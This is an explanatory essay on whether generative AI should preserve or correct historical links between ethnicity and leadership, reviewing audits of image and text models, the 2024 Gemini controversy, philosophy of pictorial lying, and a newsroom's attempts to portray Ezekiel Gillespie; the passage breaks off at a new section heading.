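# Whether generative AI should preserve or correct historical patterns linking ethnicity and leadership

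## What a model must decide when a request leaves ethnicity out

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce pictures or text in response to a written request. Some requests ask for a person in a position of authority, such as a senator, a general or a chief executive. In many countries a few ethnic groups held nearly all such positions for most of their history, while law or custom kept other groups out. The models learn from records of that history, and their output tends to carry its trace. Whether developers should leave the trace alone or change it is a matter of dispute. ("Ethnicity" in this dispute usually covers both the racial and the ethnic categories that a census would list.)

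The request "a portrait of a United States senator" specifies an office and a country but not an ethnicity. A painter could ask which senator the client meant, but an image model normally returns a picture without asking. The picture shows a face, and viewers will infer an ethnicity from its skin colour and features.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, gave an early general account of the problem. Words and pictures leave out different things: a sentence can mention "a boss" without any hint of the boss's looks, but a photograph of a boss always shows something of them. They proposed two approaches. A system can keep the picture as vague as the words, with a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Or it can return a set of pictures varied enough to cover what the words allow, which they thought more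 workable wherever a system can show several images at once. Neither approach spares the developer a decision, because someone who asks for a portrait rarely wants the back of a head, and somebody still has to choose who goes into the varied set and how many of each.

A generated image of a senator shows an appearance but doesn't establish an ethnicity, because an invented person has no ancestry to check. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) measures skin tone in generated images because skin tone is visible, whereas race is a social category that nobody can reliably infer from looks. Viewers still assign the person an ethnicity, and the dispute is about which ethnicity they see.

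Text can more easily leave ethnicity unstated. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six language models write stories and character sketches about people in six jobs, including chief executive, with 30 outputs for each combination of job, country and format. When the prompt did not ask for race or ethnicity, the median share of outputs that stated one matching the national census categories was zero for every model. The highest share in any combination was 9 out of 30. When the prompt required an ethnicity, the medians rose to between 80% and 100%.

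That near-silence is a bit misleading, because the researchers counted only explicit statements and ruled out guesses from names. In fiction, names can also convey ethnicity. *Insidious by Design* (2026) compared how four language models continued stories about characters with different South African names. The models repeatedly placed characters with Black African names, such as Mthokozisi Sithole, in township or peri-urban settings and portrayed them as sympathetic people burdened by their circumstances, with no mention of race needed to prompt this. Models sometimes state ethnicity explicitly, too. In a sample story from *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a plain prompt, included a "cheerful Mexican-American waitress, Maria".

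### Samples from a learned distribution

Text-to-image models turn written descriptions into pictures, and many of them are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to many images, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the request to guide each step. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes the result as a model that draws samples from a distribution of images.

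Their work also gives some indication of how unrequested details enter a picture. In one example, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter. They trained a second model to answer questions about the final picture from the first model's internal activity partway through generation. It answered questions about details specified in the prompt about equally well at every stage, but its answers about unrequested details improved as the picture developed. Layout and lighting were largely readable early, while answers about clothing, hair and colours improved a lot in the later stages. When a prompt asks for a senator without describing one, the model presumably fills in the face in the same way.

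A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. The line between language models and image models has blurred. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the company's language model, whereas its earlier DALL·E 3 was separate. Both types of model learn from huge collections of human work, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available internet material among the training data for its newer image models.

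What matters for the dispute is that each output is one draw. Zheng and colleagues write this as

Y ~ M(· | G, R, S)

where Y is the output, M the model, G the place, R the role and S the setting, meaning the format and the type of prompt. Behind the single draw is a share, q(a | G, R, S): how often group *a* turns up among the outputs that have a classifiable ethnicity at all. A developer who adopts a policy on ethnicity is setting, or declining to set, that share.

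Most users see only a few of a model's pictures, too few to show how often it draws each ethnicity. Pew Research Center counted 16 senators from racial or ethnic minorities in January 2025, in a chamber of 100 seats. If a model matched this and drew a white senator 84% of the time, ten independent portraits would all be of white senators about 17% of the time (0.84 to the tenth power). A user looking at those ten portraits can't tell this model from one that only ever draws white senators. The user also can't call the ethnicity in any one portrait a mistake because, as Zheng and colleagues argue, an invented character has no true identity to get wrong.

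The distribution need not match any real population, either. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested two commercial image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Both models produced strongly skewed sets of people, but the skews differed, so the models can't both accurately reflect the world's population.

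### Four kinds of request

"A portrait of a United States senator" is an open request, meaning that it doesn't state the person's ethnicity and the context doesn't settle it. Many requests about leaders are not open, and treating them all alike causes a good deal of confusion.

| Kind of request | Example for an image | Example for text | What settles ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | "A portrait of Senator Blanche Kelso Bruce" | "A short biography of Blanche Kelso Bruce" | The person's own identity |
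| Historically fixed | "The Founding Fathers at the Constitutional Convention" | "A scene on the floor of the Senate in 1860" | The record of who was there |
| Open | "A portrait of a United States senator" | "A story about a chief executive" | Nothing in the request |
| Ethnicity stated | "A portrait of a Korean American senator" | "A story about a Black chief executive" | The user |

Blanche K. Bruce was a Black senator from Mississippi in the 1870s, so a portrait of him as a white man would be wrong. "Historically fixed" also covers requests that name no one, if their subject had a known ethnic make-up, which need not be all white. The Senate's archived page *Minorities in the Senate* dates the first African American senator to 25 February 1870. A picture of the Senate in 1860 with Black members is therefore inaccurate, and so is a picture of the full Senate in 1876 without Bruce.

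When the user states an ethnicity, the main question is whether the model follows it. If a user asks for "a Korean American senator" and the model produces a white face, anyone would consider that a failure.

### Preserve and correct

The historical skew is the uneven share of leadership roles that ethnic groups held in the past, together with the trace of that unevenness in records and models. To *preserve* the skew is to let outputs follow the historical pattern, and to *correct* it is to change outputs so that they move away from that pattern toward a chosen target. Which target to choose is also disputed. "Correct" is only a label here, and people who dislike the practice would say "distort".

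Preserving the historical pattern may also require a developer to intervene, because a current model's default may already be far from it. When Zheng and colleagues asked each of their six models 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33% of actual US chief executives. This result concerns gender, but the lesson applies to ethnicity too.

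Few people would always preserve historical patterns or always correct them, and it is consistent to do both in different cases. Someone might hold that a picture of the Constitutional Convention should show the men who were there, because there is a fact about who they were, and that pictures of "a senator" should show a wider range of people than the Senate has, because there is no such fact about an invented person. Both views follow from roughly the same principle, which is to follow the facts where they exist. It requires preserving the pattern in the first case and allows correcting it in the second. Google's Gemini treated the two kinds of request alike in 2024, when it applied a push for diversity to images of historical groups.

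The opposite mix can also be coherent. A teacher showing a class today's Senate may want "a senator" to reflect its actual membership, and may still enjoy the musical *Hamilton*, which openly cast Black and Latino actors as the founders. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how image models depict the past, cites research suggesting that users accept diversity in generated images more readily when its context is open and authentic. Purpose also matters to Zheng and colleagues, who decline to use the make-up of the current workforce as the default target for invented characters but allow that it could be the right target for a user who wants to simulate a workforce.

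### Harm by depiction

Much of the case for correcting historical patterns appeals to representational harm, the harm done by how a group is depicted. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from an existing definition, under which a system causes this harm when it shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. *Back to the Communities* (2025) discusses this alongside allocative harm, where a system influences who gets things like welfare benefits or jobs and shuts some communities out.

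*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of language systems with biased associations about women, which can both reinforce the invisibility of women among leaders and contribute to unfair hiring. The paper adds a third harm, to people's ability to imagine futures for themselves. Harm is harder to locate and measure when a model draws a senator than in hiring or lending, where an investigator can look for an applicant, a decision and a lost job or loan.

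In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) sort the literature on representational harm by where researchers look for it. Some look at aggregate patterns, in which one group repeatedly appears in admired roles and another doesn't. Some look for individual outputs that stereotype or degrade, and others look for groups that are absent. An ordinary portrait of a white senator degrades nobody, so a complaint about how a model handles requests that don't mention ethnicity has to rest on aggregate patterns or absence, which are both properties of the distribution of outputs.

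Corvi and colleagues try to define representational harm using speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. For example, the words "Can you pass the salt?" serve as a request, and their effect may be that someone passes the salt. They apply the same distinctions to model outputs and define representational harm as an effect, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. They count that entrenchment as happening when the model generates an output that reproduces the hierarchy, though changes in what people believe or feel may come then or later.

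Defining the reproduction of a harmful hierarchy as entrenchment makes the concept tidier, but a series of images showing only white senators could then qualify as harmful before anyone has looked at it. A sceptic might ask whether such pictures change what viewers think, and answering that requires evidence that a definition can't provide.

### Three questions inside the dispute

The historical pattern is mostly a matter of record. According to Pew, non-Hispanic white people made up 94% of Congress and 80% of the US population in 1981. In January 2025 they made up 74% of Congress and 58% of the population. Congress had become much more diverse, but the gap between it and the country was about as wide as before. The population figures are somewhat uncertain, because the Census Bureau's own research shows that it has long undercounted Black and Latino people, but people on both sides of the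 dispute can accept the same numbers.

Hutchinson and colleagues treat pictures as communicative acts, which can inform or misinform people about a real or an imagined scene. Whether a portrait of "a senator" informs or misinforms depends heavily on where it appears. On the cover of a novel it isn't a claim about the Senate, but in a civics textbook, next to five others, it might well give pupils an idea of who serves there. The model usually has no way of knowing which use the user has in mind.

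Answers to the other two questions don't settle what a developer should do. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's study of image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but Engelmann and Susser argue that accurate depictions can still help keep a harmful hierarchy in place, and that inaccuracy alone doesn't make a depiction unjust. Zheng and colleagues make a related distinction between a reference, which records what a population looks like, and a target, which sets what outputs should look like. Women's 33% share of US chief executives is a reference. Using that figure as a target requires a further argument for why invented executives should match real ones, and choosing any other figure requires an argument too.

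## How the historical skew reaches the output, and how large it is

The skew starts with who held office, and past office-holders stay in the record when new ones arrive. On Pew's figures, a photo archive drawn half from the 1981 Congress and half from the January 2025 Congress would be 84% white. If a model matched the archive's proportions exactly, the white share of its output would still be ten points higher than in the 2025 Congress, which was 74% white.

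Photographers and writers also cover some leaders far more than others, which can increase or reduce the skew. Of the 45 people who have served as US president, only Barack Obama was not white. But he held office in the age of the smartphone, so he surely accounts for much more than one in 45 of the photographs of presidents online. A count of office-holders is therefore at best a rough guide to the pictures a model learns from.

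To reach an image model, a photograph also has to be online with text attached. The makers of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, took the pairs from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They kept those whose text seemed to fit the image and dropped duplicates and low-quality entries. The dataset stores links rather than pictures, so it shrinks as websites disappear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses a copy from September 2022 that held 90.7% of the original pairs. A caption's language can also exclude a photograph. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines two early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, both trained on the English-captioned part of a later LAION collection, which would leave out a photograph of a Brazilian minister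 captioned in Portuguese.

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people who remained in the data after these steps. Their software found about 200 million human figures large enough to classify and sorted them by perceived gender and into seven racial or ethnic groups. People classified as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A linear fit based on how often men and women appeared with particular words in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This is fairly direct evidence that skewed records produce skewed models, though only for gender. Because the labels describe only the data that remained, the study can't show how much of the skew came from who held office and how much from photographers or filters.

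In the last stage, the software draws an output from the probabilities the model has learned. Language models have a setting called temperature (T), which controls how closely the draws follow those probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so T = 1 changes nothing. Suppose a model has learned to make a fictional governor white with probability 0.8 and Latino with probability 0.2 (invented numbers). At T = 0.7, the white share rises to about 0.88. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely options needed to cover a set share of the probability, such as 90%. If three groups had probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the third would never appear at that setting. Image models have a guidance setting that, when raised, makes pictures match the request more closely but usually makes them less varied.

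Even with default settings, a language model can give nearly all the workers in an occupation the same race. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues used four language models to generate profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. Three of the models produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, and the fourth produced 1,000. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 gave 97% of its workers the same race. The figure was 86% for Mistral-medium, 79% for GPT-4 and 62% for Gemini 2.5.

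### Amplification depends on the comparison

A model amplifies a skew when its output is more skewed than the data or population it ought to resemble. The calculation is a subtraction:

amplification = output share − reference share

Suppose that 95% of the chief executives a model draws are white and 1% are Black. Every number in this example is invented.

| Reference | White share | Amplification | Black share | Amplification |
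|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned training images | 88% | +7 points | 3% | −2 points |
| Current chief executives | 80% | +15 points | 6% | −5 points |
| Whole population | 60% | +35 points | 13% | −12 points |

The white share in the same set of pictures is 7, 15 or 35 points above the reference, depending on which reference is used. For a small group, even a gap of a few points can be a large relative loss. The Black share is 2 points lower in the pictures than in the training images, which is a drop of two thirds.

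Many audits use none of these references and instead compare outputs with an even split between groups. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises one family of audits for using this target without good justification.

When training data is the reference, it is easy to pick the wrong part of it. Across 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further generated images were from a 50:50 split of men and women than training images were. (This gives the same size of gap as the subtraction above, as long as the majority group stays the same.) They compared training images whose captions named the occupation with images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.57 points on average.

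Much of that gap came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. People who write captions tend to mention what is unusual. In the training images, captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. The test prompts never mentioned gender, so the fairer comparison is with images whose captions don't mention it either. Using only those images cut the gap to 8.66 points. Choosing captions that were also worded like the prompts cut it to 4.35.

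When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the gap fell almost to zero, at 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model nearly always followed them. For captions that didn't mention gender, the gap was 2.05 points. The training pictures of mechanics still skew male, but these results shift much of the explanation from the model to the data and the way people write prompts.

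The study did not measure ethnicity, but its example of the word "president" suggests how the same thing could happen with ethnicity. Training captions containing that word named people such as Leana Wen, a president of Planned Parenthood who was born in China, and N. Srinivasan, who ran India's cricket board. The prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders, often American ones, and the captions closest to it in wording named Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Donald Trump. The model might therefore seem to have made the job whiter when its images are compared with everyone whom a caption calls "president", even though it may simply have copied official portraits. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large the effect is.

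### How auditors assign ethnicity

All the figures for ethnicity depend on somebody, or some program, deciding what group an invented person appears to belong to.

Most image audits assign perceived race with face classifiers, which are programs trained on photographs that people have labelled by perceived race. FairFace is a common one. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used it to audit five image models and reported four groups: white, Black, Asian and Indian. The four shares add up to 100%, so a face that most viewers would call Latino or Middle Eastern had to be counted in one of those groups.

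In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), Mucher, Pham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to label the race of people in images, and compared its labels with those of two team members on 300 images. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between the people and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, a related measure fell to 0.46, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the people chose "white". Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with real photographs, where agreement was 0.65 between two people and 0.64 between those people and the classifier. A better classifier won't fix this, because people also disagree about the right answer.

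Measuring skin tone avoids having to name a race, but the scales have problems. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring steps on the newer Monk scale hard to tell apart, so they computed lightness from the pixels of each face, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Shadows and lighting can distort that number.

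Skin tone is also a poor stand-in for ethnicity. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from US census shares by race, yet it produced the most varied skin tones. Faces classed as Black had an average lightness of 31.5 in that model and 50.1 in Google's Imagen 4 Fast, so two models could draw equal numbers of Black people but give them quite different skin tones.

Auditors often use names to infer the race of characters in stories. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues looked up characters' first names in Florida's voter records, where about 27 million people report their own race. They counted a character called John as 88% white and 12% other groups, matching the proportions among voters called John. This is better than treating every John as white, but it can't identify a Black character called John. The Florida records have no separate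 categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those from the names of people on Wikipedia.

Mucher and colleagues put surnames in prompts to three image models ("A person with the last name Kim") and compared the faces with census data on people who have those names. All three models roughly matched the census data for Kim, Chen and Schmidt, which point to a national origin. For surnames such as Charles, which are more common among Black Americans, the models produced too few Black faces.

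The simplest method for text is to make the model state an ethnicity, as van der Linden and colleagues did with a required field in each profile. This removes the guesswork, but it measures a forced choice, since models seldom state an ethnicity unprompted.

### Measuring variety

Once every output has a label, auditors often want one number for how mixed the set is. The usual choice is normalised Shannon entropy:

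H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. H is 0 when every picture shows the same group and 1 when all groups are equally common. With two groups, a 90:10 split gives H = 0.47.

Entropy doesn't depend on which group is larger, so a set that is 90% white and 10% Black scores the same as one that is 90% Black and 10% white. Also, no real workforce has a score of 1. Van der Linden and colleagues don't divide by log k, so their scale for four racial groups runs from 0 to 2. The US workforce averaged 1.31 across the occupations they studied. Gemini came close at 1.26, and the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83.

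Mucher and colleagues measure distance from a reference by adding up the absolute differences between each group's share of the output and its share of the reference, then halving the total. A result of 0.31 means that 31% of the pictures would have to change group for the set to match the reference.

### People and occupations in general

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for DALL·E 3 and for GPT-4o's built-in image generation. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. Few of the prompts had much to do with leadership. The figures are percentages of the people shown.

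| Perceived race | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer model's output was clearly more varied, but most of the change was a 19-point rise in the Black share of individuals. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%, and the Southeast Asian share stayed at zero. The share of individuals whose skin OpenAI classed as light fell from 90% to 59%, and the share classed as dark rose from 0% to 12%. Neither model produced a measurable share of individuals with "very dark" skin.

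OpenAI's entropy scores for race among individuals were 0.13 for DALL·E 3 and 0.36 for 4o. Both are lower than the scores of about 0.21 and 0.53 calculated from the shares in the table, probably because OpenAI averaged the scores of separate prompts. If one prompt nearly always produces images of white people and another nearly always produces images of Black people, the combined images are mixed even though each prompt's score is low.

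OpenAI also found that the share of prompts producing more than one racial group in 20 tries rose from 52% to 85%. This test is easy to pass, since a model that drew the same group 95% of the time would still pass on about 64% of prompts.

Klassert and colleagues tested five models on 151 occupations and found that, with English prompts, 43% of DALL·E 3's faces were white, the lowest share of the five. Different prompts and a different classifier may explain part of the gap from OpenAI's 90%. A commercial service may also alter a prompt before the model receives it, in which case an audit measures the whole service rather than the model alone. The other four models ranged from 68% white for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 91% for Playground v2.5. Switching from English to German prompts raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's share from 68% to 97%.

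Newer models are not reliably more varied. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The white share rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium. Klassert and colleagues found a reasonably close 68% for version 3 Medium, using other jobs and another classifier. Gupta and Brown's study is mainly about gender, and they checked only the gender labels by hand.

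Mucher and colleagues gave three models 150 prompts naming a job, a place or a surname, and generated 100 pictures per prompt from each model. The average distance from census shares was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Compared with census shares, Flux and Imagen showed too many white people and Stable Diffusion showed too few, while all three showed too few Black people. Imagen produced 172 faces classed as Black across all prompts, although the prompts included places and surnames with large Black populations.

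The language models' profiles show a different pattern. Averaged over four models and 41 occupations, white workers were 31 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 above. Part of the white shortfall arises because the statistics count a worker who is both white and Hispanic under both headings, whereas the models almost always gave one label. For example, if six of ten workers were white and not Hispanic, two were white and Hispanic, and two were Black, the statistics would put the white share at 80%. A model that reproduced the same ten workers but labelled the white Hispanic workers only as Hispanic would show 60%.

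The Black shortfall is harder to dismiss, since far fewer Hispanic Americans identify as Black. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish a shift, where a model adds or removes a group across most jobs, from exaggeration, where it overstates a group in jobs where that group is already common. Black workers were nearly absent from most occupations but appeared in a few, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. Exaggeration was strongest for Asian workers and much milder for Hispanic workers. Yet even Gemini, the most racially varied of the four models, made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

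### Leaders

There is less evidence on leaders in particular, and for images it doesn't show that models consistently depict white people more often in positions of authority than in other roles. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) comes closest to finding such a pattern. People who labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 classed 70% of those in high-income roles, including chief executive and politician, as white, compared with 43% in low-income roles such as janitor and farmer. They classed 3% of the first group and 32% of the second as Latino. But the high-income group also includes doctors, scientists and engineers, and the study gives no figure for how well the labellers agreed. The newer Flux-1 showed no such gap, because it drew mostly white people in both groups.

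Klassert and colleagues' results look more like Flux-1's. Across their five models, faces in "Business & Management" were 76% white and 5% Black, about the same as in other fields. The whitest category was construction and maintenance, at 79%. In Gupta and Brown's data, judges were the whitest of the 20 occupations at 69%, but librarians and receptionists were only about two points behind. A model that draws nearly everyone as white will also draw white leaders, even if it doesn't link ethnicity to rank.

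The default chief executive also varies by model. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew more Asian chief executives than census data would predict. In the example images in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Grok-2 and Stable Diffusion XL drew older white men, while FLUX, Gemini and DALL·E 3 drew white or Asian women. These images are too few to show how often each model produces such results, but they rule out a single default across the industry.

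The link between ethnicity and rank was much stronger in stories, at least in 2023. Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five language models of that year, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. Some prompts described characters of equal standing, and white people made up 71% to 84% of those characters, depending on the model and setting. These shares are close to saturation, because the counting method would give about 81% for stories that contained only Johns and Sarahs in equal numbers.

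Other prompts set one character above another, such as a software developer who mentors a new employee or a doctor who treats a patient. The table shows how many times some common names appeared in each position in the stories about work.

| Name | Main group among people with the name | Dominant role | Subordinate role |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | White (88%) | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Sarah | White (75%) | 6,822 | 5,193 |
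| Maria | Latino (72%) | 333 | 4,087 |
| Jamal | Black (73%) | 1 | 154 |
| Priya | Asian (68%) | 0 | 490 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71%) | 0 | 46 |

According to the study's headline, people from minorities are hundreds to thousands of times more likely to encounter subordinate portrayals. The ratios are this large because the count of dominant roles is close to zero, so the raw counts are more informative, and they are still striking. An audit limited to characters of equal status would have missed the pattern, because Maria and Priya mostly appeared in these stories as characters who needed help. The dominant characters are more often mentors and doctors than heads of organizations, though, so this is evidence about authority in a broad sense.

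Later models may behave differently. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt telling the model to give every character an ethnicity. In stories about management, Claude over-represented both white characters and Asian or Pacific Islander ones. Llama also over-represented Asian and Pacific Islander characters but under-represented white ones.

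The researchers requested 24 stories at a time, which probably increases the variety because each new story follows the earlier ones. Van der Linden and colleagues sent every request separately to avoid this effect. When the researchers asked Llama to explain its mix of managers, Llama's reply was that it might have been trying to correct a historical imbalance. The researchers treat such replies as more generated text, not as a report of what happened inside the model.

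## The case for preserving the pattern

The arguments for preserving historical patterns reached a wide public in February 2024, soon after Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, a report for the technology site The Verge, Robertson describes what Gemini produced when asked for "a US senator from the 1800s". The pictures showed what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. Two Black men served in the Senate in the 19th century, but no woman served until 1922.

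People disliked such pictures for different reasons. Some cared about accuracy, and some wanted past exclusion to be remembered. Others objected that Google had tampered with users' requests, or that a technology company should not try to change how society is depicted.

### Accuracy

Google itself accepted the accuracy argument. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained as a senior vice president of the company that someone who asks for football players may well want a range of people, but that a request about people in a particular historical context should get an accurate response. Orders from the United States government have since adopted a version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

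1. Some people ask for a picture or a story because they want to know what the past was like.
2. An output that gives a real group an ethnic make-up it never had gives those people false information.
3. Developers should not build products that give false information to people who are trying to learn.
4. So, when a request concerns the real past, the output should follow the historical pattern.

Adding diversity does cause errors of this kind. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that two methods of adding it lowered the accuracy of pictures of historical events by about 11% on average. Accuracy is hard to check, though, because the historical record has gaps. *Synthetic History* relied on a language model's estimates of who plausibly took part in each activity, and describes them as a coarse approximation.

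The obvious objection is that everyone knows these pictures are invented, so nobody is using them to make a claim about the past. That depends on when people use a picture to make a claim, which philosophers have studied in some detail.

In August 1997 the British newspaper The Mirror printed an edited photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed apparently about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. Oxford University Press's *How pictures can lie* (2019) argues that the newspaper lied and did not merely mislead. A person who misleads keeps some deniability. Someone who says "I have to work late" to hide plans for a party can later insist that they never denied going. The Mirror had no such deniability, because printing the photograph committed it to the claim that the two were about to kiss. Everyday usage also seems to allow for lying with pictures, as *An empirical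 perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023) found in an experiment with 623 people.

A portrait of an unnamed senator is different because it has no real sitter to misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes genre pictures, which show a kind of thing but no particular instance of it. It also describes Kendall Walton's theory that pictures are props in games of make-believe, in which the viewer imagines seeing what the picture shows. On Walton's view, someone looking at the portrait can imagine a senator without coming to believe anything about the Senate.

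But people can also learn from pictures that show a type rather than a particular individual. The robin in a field guide may not depict any real robin, but a reader could still fairly complain if its breast were blue. A portrait captioned "a typical senator of 1850" works in much the same way.

Dominic Lopes, another philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia, observes that a picture specifies some properties of its subject and leaves others open. If it shows a man's beard, it leaves open whether he has a dimpled chin. A colour portrait can hardly leave skin tone open, but it specifies the skin tone of only one imaginary person. A claim about senators in general needs something more, such as a caption or a question that the picture is supposed to answer. Gemini's pictures had something like a caption, because the accompanying text introduced them as images "featuring diverse US senators from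 the 1800s", which implies that there were such senators.

It is less clear who would be making that claim. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the people who deal with it can sanction it. An image model probably fails the second requirement, but they also discuss AI systems that generate assertions on behalf of people. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers on the question hold a chatbot's owners responsible for its speech. The paper disagrees, arguing that people can't make sense of talking to a chatbot without attributing the speech to it.

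The accuracy argument doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's output asserts anything. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory starts from widely accepted theories on which the output is strictly meaningless, because nobody produces it in order to communicate. He still allows that trusting a chatbot may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person. If people reasonably rely on outputs, a false one can mislead them even when nobody has asserted anything. In practice, then, the argument applies when the person asking would reasonably use the output to learn about the past. Someone who asks for "the Senate in 1850" probably would, while someone who asks for "a senator" usually wouldn't.

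Accuracy doesn't always favour the historical pattern, either. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) explain in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion* how someone can use an accurate, unedited picture to make a false assertion. A photograph of Congress in 1981 is a good record of 1981 but a wrong answer to a question about Congress in 2025, which was much less white. A model that relies on old photographs to depict today's legislature makes the same mistake.

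Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, is suspicious of the people who raised the complaint. She writes that conservative commentators treated technical errors as proof of a plot against white people, while the real erasure of marginalised workers in AI companies got less attention. Phan agrees that the images may have been inaccurate, so her criticism does not refute the argument's premises. It does raise the fair question of whether people who invoke accuracy also want it when a model errs in the opposite direction.

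### The portraits of Ezekiel Gillespie

Ezekiel Gillespie was a Black civil rights leader in Milwaukee. Election officials refused him a ballot in 1865, so he sued and won in the Wisconsin Supreme Court in Gillespie v. Palmer. Few photographs of him survive. In March 2025 the Milwaukee Independent, a local news outlet, tried to make new portraits with ChatGPT, which passed the instructions on to OpenAI's image model DALL·E.

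By the newspaper's count, none of the 48 images correctly showed Gillespie as a Black man. Some showed a white man, and in others his race was unclear. The staff tried describing his skin tone, hair texture and facial structure, and using phrases such as "African American civil rights leader". ChatGPT would repeat the instruction correctly but still produce a picture of a white man. A few months earlier, the same newsroom had made pictures of Abraham Lincoln and Alexander Hamilton without this problem.

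This was a newsroom's experience, not a controlled test, and the account is a bit inconsistent. In the same account, some images came fairly close to Gillespie's looks after a great deal of effort, and most of the Lincoln images were flawed in other ways. Fame must explain part of the difference, since a model has presumably learned from thousands of pictures of Lincoln and very few of Gillespie. But fame can't explain why the system ignored the words "Black man".

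In Gillespie's case, the accuracy argument requires a developer to change the default, because the default makes the picture false. The same argument applies to a Black leader's identity as to George Washington's, so anyone who wanted Gemini to stop drawing Black founders for the sake of accuracy should also want DALL·E to stop drawing Gillespie as white.

The Milwaukee Independent later tried again with GPT-4o's image generator and succeeded. Besides a portrait, the staff made four scenes that nobody had photographed, in the style of 1860s wet-plate photographs. One showed white officials refusing Gillespie his ballot, and another showed him meeting a legal clerk to draft the lawsuit. The newspaper wants people to treat these images as part of the archive, which seems questionable on grounds of accuracy. Gillespie's ethnicity is now right, but the model made up the room, the clerk and the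 officials' faces, and viewers may trust these details because the images look like old photographs.

### The memory of exclusion
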